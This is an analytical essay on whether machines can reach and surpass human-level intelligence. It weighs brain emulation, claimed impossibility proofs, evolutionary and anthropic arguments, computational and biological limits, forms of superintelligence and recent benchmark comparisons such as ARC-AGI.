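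Simulations have progressed too. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple computer model from the fly's wiring that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and starts to feed. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex of about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections. This simulation is more a computing achievement than an emulation in Chalmers's sense, because the team assembled the cortex from databases of cell types and connections, not from a scan of one mouse, and did not show that it could do what a mouse does.

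Decades after the worm's wiring diagram was published, modellers were still struggling to reproduce the animal's behaviour, because the diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, or how chemical signals and learning change the connections. The fly results suggest that simple models can still capture some behaviours. Together these results suggest that emulating small brains is technically feasible, but they are little help in estimating how long it would take to emulate a human brain. Even a successful emulation would only match the person it copied, so Chalmers needs a further premise to conclude that machines can exceed the human level.

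### Exact copies and equal function

Sceptics of the existence argument point out that no computer can perfectly simulate a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. They conclude that simulating a brain, which is far more complex, must be hopeless. They are right about the pendulum. Its motion is chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting position grows exponentially. If the error grows tenfold every second, each extra decimal place of precision extends the accurate prediction by only one second, and nobody can measure the starting position to unlimited precision.

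But this standard would also rule out a second real pendulum. Two double pendulums from the same factory, released from what looks like the same position, soon move differently. A simulation can likewise reproduce the typical behaviour of a double pendulum without predicting where a particular one will be in a minute. Similarly, a doctor who slept badly will have different patterns of neural activity from the day before but can still diagnose measles. An artificial doctor would need to make good diagnoses, not reproduce a particular doctor's neural activity, which is why Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour.

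Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a more elaborate case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They argue that the brain is a complex system, and that mathematics cannot model such systems well enough to predict their behaviour, because averaging over time and space loses information and the behaviour depends on more than the last step or two. They also argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, and so conclude that AGI is mathematically impossible.

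Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers Landgrebe and Smith in detail. He points out that computer science has real proofs of impossibility, such as Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith mention this result as a model but offer no comparable proof. They write that complex systems don't fit "any known type" of mathematical model, which leaves open types that nobody knows yet. They rule out help from a revolution in mathematics on the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also notes that the textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic and denies that they are incomprehensible.

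Rapaport's appeal to future mathematics is the weaker half of his reply, since it could defend almost any project. In the stronger half, he disputes the claim that emulation is the only way. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system works in great detail, from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Most AI researchers want simulation. There is no generic human brain to copy in any case, and a machine only has to perform within the range of human ability.

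Landgrebe and Smith also count steam engines as complex systems, although engineers have built them for three centuries without predicting exactly how the steam moves. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, a standard that no human driver meets. Rapaport asks only that the cars have fewer serious accidents than people. He compares their whole argument to a proof that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

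Later evidence counts against one of Landgrebe and Smith's more specific claims, that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. By July 2023, Rapaport had written that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. Its developers had trained a network on text, much of it written by people, without a model of the brain or new mathematics of complex systems. This suggests a route to human abilities that avoids emulation.

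### Learning from human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that a computer could do it in principle. But they claim to prove that finding the right program by learning from data would take an astronomical amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method that exists or ever will. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that meets this condition:

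$$p \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

- $n$ is the number of bits that describe a situation.
- $p$ is the probability that the program, given a random situation, does something that a person might do in it.
- $c$ is the probability of doing so by chance, which is the number of behaviours a person might display in the situation divided by the number of all possible behaviours.
- $\epsilon(n)$ is a margin above chance. It may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of $n$.

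So the program has to be only slightly more human-like than random behaviour, and the learning method may fail most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. Their theorem is that the task is intractable, meaning that, on standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no method can do it in time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$.

The proof borrows its difficulty from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the examples are strings of bits, each with a yes-or-no answer. Someone guarantees that either a short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. The argument then runs by contradiction:

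1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to the method, as if the strings were situations and the answers were behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly none.

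This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 2. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies the method to whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. This is valid only if the method works for every distribution a computer can sample from in a reasonable time. The assumption is easy to miss because $\mathcal{D}$ stands for human behaviour in the informal account and for an arbitrary distribution in the formal one.

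If $\mathcal{D}$ is arbitrary, it can be a distribution that nobody could learn, such as the outputs of a cryptographic function designed to look random. The theorem then shows that some patterns a computer can easily produce are impossible to learn efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. But step 2 fails if $\mathcal{D}$ is restricted to human behaviour, which has far more structure than those outputs. A person's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess.

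The mathematics isn't specific to people, so Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, even though machines have done this well since 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell light images from dark ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude that existing systems seem human-like only in undemanding tests and are "wrong in exponentially many situations". These systems do make errors that people wouldn't, but the theorem cannot show that the errors must persist unless it applies to human behaviour.

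Some human behaviour really is unlearnable, and someone might use it to try to repair the proof. For example, people can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no amount of data would let a machine predict the result. As Guerzhoy says, this isn't an interesting failure, since a person without the key couldn't predict the result either. He claims to show only that human behaviour hasn't been proved unlearnable, not that it is learnable. A sound proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and deal with inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that suit a learning method to some patterns and not others. The current proof has the same limitation as the no-free-lunch theorem.

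A child learns to behave like a human from a limited sample of human behaviour, so at least some learners can do this. But children start with inductive biases from evolution. An engineer would need to find biases that work about as well, and the existence of children doesn't show how hard that is.

### How hard evolution's search was

Chalmers's other argument starts from the fact that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically, without intelligence or foresight to guide it. Since people have both, they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. He calls this a prima facie case and lists possible objections, such as that evolution might have needed an enormous amount of luck.

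Shulman and Bostrom split the argument into two versions. In one, engineers repeat evolution on a computer. To estimate the computing power needed, they start with 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, then multiply by ten to account for other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOPS to finish in one year, though their own inputs seem to put the lower figure nearer 10^34. Either lower figure is at least trillions of times what the fastest supercomputers can do.

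Engineers could save a great deal of computation, because evolution didn't select specifically for intelligence. Much of the selection acted on immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. But Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether the savings would be five orders of magnitude or 25, so this version of the argument gives little reason for confidence.

The other version is that if a blind process produced intelligence, the problem can't be very hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own, without repeating evolution. This is closer to how people usually use the human example, but it is subject to what Shulman and Bostrom call an observation selection effect. Only planets that produce intelligent life have anyone on them to ask how intelligence arose, so everyone who asks will find that evolution succeeded on their planet,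 however rare such planets are.

Suppose a million planets have life, and two hypotheses seem equally likely before we consider our own existence. If intelligence is easy to evolve, half of the planets produce it. If it is hard, exactly one does.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that produce intelligent life | 500,000 | 1 |
| Chance that a planet chosen in advance produces it | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
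| Share of intelligent species that find it arose on their own planet | 100% | 100% |

We are here because Earth is a planet where intelligence evolved, and a species on the single lucky planet in the hard case would observe the same thing. By this reasoning, our existence leaves the odds at fifty-fifty. We would have much stronger evidence if, instead of starting from our own planet, astronomers had picked one of these planets at random, before looking, and then found intelligent life there. That would be 500,000 times more likely if intelligence is easy, so they could be almost certain that it is.

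Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is right. The reasoning follows from the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. A rival view adds the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers like you. In the example, the easy hypothesis implies 500,000 times as many planets with observers like you. If those planets have about equal populations, adding SIA restores the odds of 500,000 to one.

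Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room, and you learn that you are in one of the first ten. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, you should be 99% sure of heads, because only one person in a hundred would be in those rooms after tails. Under SIA, you should have favoured tails by 100 to one before you learned your room number, and learning it brings you back to even odds.

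SIA would be very convenient for the existence argument. In Shulman and Bostrom's version of the hard hypothesis, only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligence, and SIA would outweigh almost any biological evidence for that hypothesis. But SIA also implies that if you give any chance at all to the existence of infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain of it. Many people would take that as a reason to distrust SIA, and therefore any argument for AI that depends on it.

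Even under SSA, some of the biological record remains informative. The selection effect guarantees that we will find whatever steps our own ancestors needed, but it doesn't guarantee that similar abilities evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, are also impressively intelligent. If evolving such abilities from primitive nervous systems required extraordinary luck, we would not expect several species to have done it.

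Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge gaps in this evidence. All these animals inherited nervous systems that evolved only once, so the luck could have come before their lineages split. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that couldn't scale up to human intelligence, much as a chess program can't be scaled up into a general one. And no other living species has reached the human level, though humans may have prevented that by driving the other hominids to extinction.

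Intelligence appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. Suppose its evolution required several hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than that whole period. The chance of completing $n$ such steps within a time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. With seven steps, about 21% of the planets that succeed would do so as early as Earth did, since 0.8^7 ≈ 0.21. With a hundred steps, only about one in five billion would. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and the same model makes it very likely that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

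The physicist Brandon Carter used the same timing to argue that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved in much less than four billion years, we would be unusually late. But if it usually took much longer than a planet lasts, the few intelligent species that existed would still find that they had evolved within their planet's lifetime. Carter saw no reason to expect the typical time to fall between these extremes, so he concluded that it is probably far longer than the lifetime of a planet like Earth. His conclusion is compatible with a small number of hard steps, because even one step can be arbitrarily hard.

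How much this luck matters to engineers depends on which step in evolution needed it. Engineers can skip the origin of life and the first complex cells, since computers run on electricity and don't need a metabolism. But if the first neurons required the luck, engineers might have to solve the same problem, although models of single neurons have predicted the behavior of real ones impressively well.

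The argument also needs a link between what is hard for evolution and what is hard for people. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this link depends on how good engineers are at finding new methods, which we can't learn from the history of life. Someone confident enough in engineers' ability wouldn't need the evolutionary argument. The best evidence of that ability is what engineers have built.

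## Whether theory or biology sets a ceiling at the human level

An emulated brain would show that machines can reach the human level, but it would only match the person it copied. The conclusion therefore also needs premise 4, that nothing fixes the human level as the maximum. Intelligence surely has limits of some kind, but premise 4 is false only if one of them stops machines at about the level people have already reached.

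### Undecidable and intractable problems

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Then someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop on reading its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H predicts that the program would stop, and stopping if H predicts that it would run forever. When D reads its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts for D, so H is wrong about at least one program.

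Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem in 1931. He showed that if a consistent system of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a computer could check its proofs, some true statements about numbers can't be proved within that system.

Both theorems apply to every computer, however powerful. They would keep machines below the human level only if people were exempt, as Lucas and Penrose claimed. For each formal system the incompleteness theorem covers, Gödel constructed a sentence that is true but unprovable if the system is consistent. Lucas argued that a mathematician can see that this sentence is true. But she can see this only if she knows that the system is consistent, and a computer can also prove that *if* the system is consistent, the sentence is true. People can be wrong about whether a system is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic, and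 in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that they led to a contradiction.

People don't have a general method for Turing's problem either. Take a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and stops if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, a question mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. Turing's theorem rules out a single method for all programs, but one solver can still settle more cases than another. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished working out which five-state Turing machines, a class of very simple programs, ever stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps.

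Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. For many scheduling and packing problems, the best known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with problem size. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. This limits what extra speed can achieve, but brains face the same growth, and there is no good evidence that they can avoid it.

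These results also concern exact answers to the hardest cases. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that no computer could play provably perfect chess, yet programs play very strongly using rules of thumb and a tiny fraction of the computation perfect play would require. The hardest cases of the travelling salesman problem are also difficult to solve exactly, but in 2006 William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route connecting 85,900 points in a microchip layout.

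Genewein and colleagues list several other limits on any superintelligence, such as the speed of light, the Landauer limit and the time that physical experiments take. They admit that these limits do little to help predict whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the limits apply to every finite system, and none falls at the human level.

### Limits set by the task

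Some tasks have a best possible result, and people have already reached it in a few, such as tic-tac-toe. Randomness can also set a limit. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and you have to guess each toss. The best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 70% of the time, and no amount of intelligence will improve on that without more information about the tosses. But in experiments of this kind, many people guess heads on only about 70% of the tosses. They are then right about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so they fall short of the limit even in this simple task.

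Weather forecasting has a limit because small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until the forecast is useless. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that detailed forecasts for the middle latitudes could never reach much beyond two weeks, and that cutting the initial errors to a tenth would extend them by up to five days. This limit would prevent even a superintelligence from forecasting the weather on a particular day next year, but it is still beyond what an unaided person can forecast by looking at the sky.

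It is harder to say whether performance across all tasks together has a maximum. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) notes that the universal intelligence scale he devised with Legg has one, the score of the uncomputable agent AIXI. But whether a scale has a maximum depends on its units, so this doesn't by itself show that intelligence has a limit. If $I$ is a score that can approach 1 but never reach it, then $1/(1-I)$ measures the same thing and has no maximum. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for a game like chess, though he adds that a tiny advantage might be decisive in a competition. He doubts that people are close to the maximum but says he can't rule it out.

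Limits of this kind therefore have to be checked task by task. If most of what people do were like tic-tac-toe, premise 4 would be false. Premise 4 is probably true of research, engineering and medicine, where people regularly improve on earlier solutions.

### Learning from human concepts

One proposed limit, the "abstraction barrier", would fall near the human level. Genewein and colleagues describe this hypothesis, which their co-author Alexander Lerchner formulated. Current systems learn mainly from what people have written, so they may only be able to recombine human concepts. If so, their superhuman results would come entirely from speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text but including no science later than Newton's predecessors. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without the concepts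 of calculus or electromagnetism.

This example is weaker than it looks as a comparison with people, because no individual scholar got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. That took generations of scholars and new experiments. A fairer test would compare the model with one person, or give many copies of it the time and instruments those generations had.

Lerchner's stronger claim is that computation alone can't discover new concepts, because only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to the physical world. If he is right, more computing power won't remove the barrier. If the barrier comes only from the training data, systems could learn by interacting with the world, as people do, although running experiments would slow them down. Even if the barrier remains, Genewein and colleagues think large groups of human-level systems might do far more than a single system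 could.

### What limited the human brain

Biology gives reason to think the human level isn't the maximum, because several limits on the evolution of brains wouldn't apply to machines.

The best-known biological limit on human brain size is birth. A human baby's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis, and anthropologists long thought that this was why human babies are born so helpless. In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued that the timing of birth is instead set by the mother's metabolism, which can't support a larger baby. Either way, the limit comes from pregnancy, so it doesn't apply to computers.

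The human brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, though it makes up only about 2% of the body's weight. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that a primate with a human-sized body and brain would have to spend more than nine hours a day eating if all its food were raw. They suggest that our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking.

Faster signals would make a brain bulkier. In nerve fibres with an insulating sheath, speed increases roughly in proportion to the fibre's diameter, so doubling the speed means about four times the cross-section. Thicker fibres also push neurons further apart, which cancels part of the gain. Thinner fibres are less reliable, because neurons send signals by opening tiny channels in their membranes, and these channels sometimes open at random. In 2005 Aldo Faisal and colleagues found that in fibres thinner than about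 a tenth of a micrometre, a single channel opening by accident could set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres in real brains are about that size, so evolution may have come close to a physical limit here. That limit doesn't apply to computer chips, because they don't use membrane channels.

Natural selection favours a bigger or better brain only while the benefits outweigh drawbacks such as needing more food and making birth more dangerous. Human intelligence therefore reflects roughly where these balanced for one species of ape, not how intelligent a system can be. Machines have different drawbacks, so there is no reason to expect the best machine design to have human-level ability.

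Differences among people are also evidence of room for improvement. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores, and people whose brains are the same size and use the same energy can differ greatly in ability. A commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* gives the example of John von Neumann, who helped found both game theory and modern computing and whose brain used about as much power as anyone else's.

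Genes account for some of these differences. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues studied about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with scores on intelligence tests, each with a tiny effect. Almost certainly nobody has the favourable variant in every region, so the most intelligent person alive is probably not the most intelligent person possible. Breeders have taken other traits with many small genetic causes far beyond their original range. Meat chickens from a 2005 line weigh more than four times as much at eight weeks as those from a 1957 line, though such birds also suffer from problems their ancestors didn't have. Nobody knows whether genetic effects on intelligence would keep adding up in the same way.

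### Comparisons with other primates

In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved the brains of four men into a uniform suspension and counted the cell nuclei. They found an average of 86 billion neurons, about what they would expect in a typical primate brain scaled up to human size. The commenters put the cerebral cortex at 16.3 billion neurons in a human and 9.1 billion in a gorilla, or 56% as many. The extra neurons seem to have had an effect far out of proportion to their number. If evolution could get from apes to people with a modest increase in the same kind of tissue, it would be surprising if no further increase could help.

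Neuron counts don't fully explain human abilities. Long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice the human number, but they haven't invented writing. In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 human children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems with objects, space and quantities, but much better at learning from others and understanding their intentions. Much of the gap between adult humans and apes may therefore come from thousands of years of accumulated culture, which people can absorb because they are good at learning from one another.

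This weakens the case that a slightly better brain would be much more powerful, but it also suggests another way for machines to surpass people. If human power depends largely on sharing knowledge, systems that could share it faster and more accurately might gain a great deal without being any better at solving individual problems.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates three ways in which a system could far exceed people:

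- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Speed superintelligence needs the fewest new assumptions. If engineers could run a human-level mind on a computer, faster hardware would speed it up. Bostrom estimates that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of thinking in about nine hours.

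Hutter warns that speed isn't the same as intelligence. Someone who thought a million times faster could do a thousand years of mathematics in a day but would still have to wait months for the results of a clinical trial. They would have much longer to consider each observation, but observations wouldn't arrive any sooner, and there is probably a limit to how much anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

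Collective superintelligence depends on how well minds work together. Software has a large advantage here, because a programmer can copy a trained system along with everything it has learned, whereas a new human researcher needs decades of education. But many tasks have steps that must happen in order. If a tenth of the work must be done this way, even a million copies can finish at most ten times faster than one. Hutter adds that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but it isn't obvious that intelligence keeps increasing as groups grow, or that larger groups make better decisions. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and to take no more than a tenth of the time.

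Quality superintelligence is the hardest of Bostrom's three forms to argue for, because nobody has seen an example. Bostrom illustrates it with the gap between people and other animals. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would presumably still not discover calculus, and a quality superintelligence might likewise have abilities that people lack. He also argues that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others. But a fast mind could build a smarter one only if smarter minds are possible, so this argument doesn't remove the need for evidence that they are.

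### Chalmers's extension premise

Chalmers has an argument that covers quality as well. He calls a method of building intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it and so produce more intelligent systems. His argument for "AI+", meaning AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, runs as follows:

1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
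2. If so, they will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.

Not every method of creating intelligence is extendible. Chalmers gives the example of sex, since better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. But a program that people wrote or trained can usually be improved, for example with a better learning algorithm or more training. So the argument is stronger for the machine learning systems that companies are now building than for the brain emulations in the previous section.

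The third step cannot prove that there is no ceiling, because it assumes that extending the method will keep producing more intelligence. Chalmers considers several obstacles. Intelligence might have a limit, returns might diminish, or a method might get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change makes the system worse although a very different design would be better. He sees little reason to think that people are close to any limit imposed by physics or computation, and he would find it surprising if evolution had only recently reached one. The extension premise is a reasonable expectation about engineering, since people rarely build the best possible version of something the first time, but that is much weaker evidence that a particular method will keep working.

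### The levelling-off objection

*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* suggests that intelligence might level off just above the human range, at an IQ of 210. The objection is best put in terms of tasks. Suppose people mostly want intelligence for making good decisions about markets, politics and other people, where chance and missing information matter a great deal. Then an excellent human adviser might already be close to the best possible one, and a much more intelligent machine would be only slightly more useful. Hutter admits that the universal intelligence scale doesn't exclude this.

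Human ability is very unlikely to be the ceiling for most tasks. The constraints that held back the evolution of brains don't limit how well a bridge can be designed or a disease diagnosed. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) considers it quite unlikely that people have the maximum level of general intelligence even for the environment they evolved in. Goertzel, a long-time AGI researcher, says the AI community broadly agrees on this, though agreement among people who hope to build AGI isn't strong evidence.

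Even a ceiling at 210 would leave machines considerable room to outperform humans. Another commenter notes that an AGI no more intelligent than the best humans would still be transformative if it ran a thousand times faster. If correct, the objection rules out quality superintelligence but not speed or collective superintelligence.

Progress might also level off for reasons unrelated to any maximum level of intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that AI systems improving themselves might stop well below the limits of intelligence, and that different attempts might stop at different levels. If so, a stall just above the human level would show that one approach had reached its limit, and another might go further.

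### Deutsch: people as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that any mind could understand. He bases this on Turing's discovery that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. He thinks people are similarly universal because they can create explanations and, with enough time and memory, could reach any explanation. If he is right, machines could differ from people only in speed and memory, and people could make up for both by using computers.

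The argument is hard to refute because it concerns what people could do in principle. But a difference of "only speed and memory" can be very large. If a system performs 10^15 operations per second, a person working by hand at one operation per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work. The person could also follow every step without understanding the result.

Universal learners can also differ in efficiency. Two learners might both be able to reach every explanation, while one needs ten experiments and the other ten thousand. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of this kind of efficiency. Deutsch's view is therefore compatible with machines that are far more capable than people in practice, and that even find the right explanation much sooner. If he is right, people could eventually understand anything such a machine discovered.

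### Pinker and Schwitzgebel: no single scale

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the idea of general intelligence is nearly meaningless. He defines intelligence as using information to reach a goal in an environment, so he sees as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and environments. For example, an intelligent strategy for winning a basketball game would be stupid for someone trying to lose it. He sees no reason why the best driving system should also be good at looking after children, and he expects engineers to keep building better devices for particular purposes, not one system that can solve everything.

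This is a good argument against an all-powerful intelligence, but premise 4 doesn't require such an intelligence. Pinker allows that artificial systems can match or exceed natural ones. If engineers built separate devices that served most of people's purposes better than people do, and connected them, the combined system would be more capable than people in the sense used here, whether or not it had anything worth calling "general intelligence". Pinker might reply that engineers would have to build a new device for each purpose, while people can learn new skills themselves. But people's ability to learn also came from natural selection, and he gives no reason why machines couldn't have it.

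Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop a related objection in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They too define intelligence by goals and environments, and they argue that combining performance on all of them into a single score requires arbitrary choices. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with occasional mistakes that hardly any human would make. A system could therefore fail obviously at one task and still be intelligent, or score high on an IQ test without having broad abilities.

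A small example shows how much the choice of weights matters. Each system has a score out of ten on two kinds of task.

| | Mathematics | Understanding a scene |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 7 |
| System A | 9 | 4 |
| System B | 9 | 8 |

If the two tasks count equally, System A and the person both total 13. Giving mathematics slightly more weight puts System A ahead, and giving it slightly less puts the person ahead. System B scores higher than the person whatever the weights, because it is better at both tasks.

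Even without a single scale of intelligence, one system can be more capable than another if it is better at every task on a list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that machines will outperform people at virtually all tasks. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines work differently from brains. The claim that a system outperforms people at *most* tasks is easier to satisfy, but it depends on which tasks are counted and how finely they are divided, so it needs a stated list, such as the work that people are paid to do at a computer. Their argument also counts against the levelling-off objection, because without a single scale there is no one point at which intelligence could level off.

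### From "no known barrier" to "possible"

None of these arguments establishes a ceiling at the human level, but that doesn't prove that more capable systems are possible. For about two thousand years, geometers knew of no reason they couldn't divide every angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that some angles can't be divided this way.

How much a failure to find a barrier should count depends on how likely people were to find one if it existed. Let $b$ be the probability you gave to a barrier before anyone looked, and $d$ the chance that the search would have found it. If the search finds nothing, the probability of a barrier becomes

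$$\frac{b(1-d)}{1-bd}$$

If something has a 50% probability of existing, a failed search lowers that probability to about 9% when the search had a 90% chance of finding it if it existed, but only to 44% when that chance was 20%.

Mathematicians have thoroughly studied what computers can't do since the 1930s, and the limits they have found apply to people and machines alike. But nobody has a good theory of how intelligence depends on design, data and computing power, so an obstacle to building much smarter systems could easily have escaped notice. Guerzhoy rejects the impossibility proof by van Rooij and colleagues but agrees with them that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

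In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind assumes that AI progress will not stop at the level of the most capable humans, partly because the company knows of no principled argument that it would. A safety plan can reasonably rely on this assumption without proof because it has to cover dangers that may never arise, but the assumption would not be enough for an investor who needed to know that the technology would work.

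The lack of a known barrier is, on its own, only weak support for premise 4. The positive evidence matters more and is strongest for speed. If a machine can do what a person does, nothing discussed here would prevent a faster machine from doing it sooner, apart from the cost of running it. The constraints on brains and the differences among people make it likely that better minds are also physically possible, but they don't show how to build one or how much better it could be.

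## How current systems compare with people in tests

Machines that already beat people are more direct evidence for premise 4 than the limits of brains are. If a machine does a task better than the best people can, human ability is not the upper limit for that task. A machine's failure proves much less, because it shows only what one system could not do at one time. For example, when the ARC-AGI-3 test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Six months later, a new model scored at least 62.7%.

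How impressive a score is depends on which people the machine is compared with.

### The choice of people

ARC-AGI-2 is the 2025 successor to Chollet's abstract puzzles. Ordinary people averaged 60% on it, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, but each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts. A system that scored 95% would easily beat the average person but still fail some puzzles that people had solved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 90.4%.

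The same gap appears in *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles based on analogies. Eighty undergraduates gave the right answer 69% of the time on average, but at least two of them solved 96% of the tasks. The average falls to 58% if typing mistakes count as errors.

A large gap of this kind is what simple probability predicts. Suppose ten people try a puzzle independently and each has a 42% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is

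$$1 - 0.58^{10} - 10 \times 0.42 \times 0.58^{9} \approx 0.96$$

So a panel can solve nearly every puzzle in a set although its typical member fails more than half of them.

"Human level" means different things in different tests because the comparison groups differ. *VISTA* (2026) compares an AI system with people on several visual tests. The human reference is the median score of people recruited online for one set of games, and the accuracy of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree for a set of visual puzzles. A machine would have to beat the best people to show that human intelligence is not a ceiling, but one that beat typical people at most tasks would already be more capable than most of us.

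### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, designed the games and describes their design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and get no instructions, so they have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another.

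The score for a level measures how efficiently the system learned it:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

- $h$ is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level.
- $a$ is the number of actions the system took.

A system that needs twice as many actions as the median person scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A cap limits the reward for beating the human median. Later levels count for more, so a system that completes only three levels of a five-level game can score at most 40%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking does not lower the score, because only actions in the game count.

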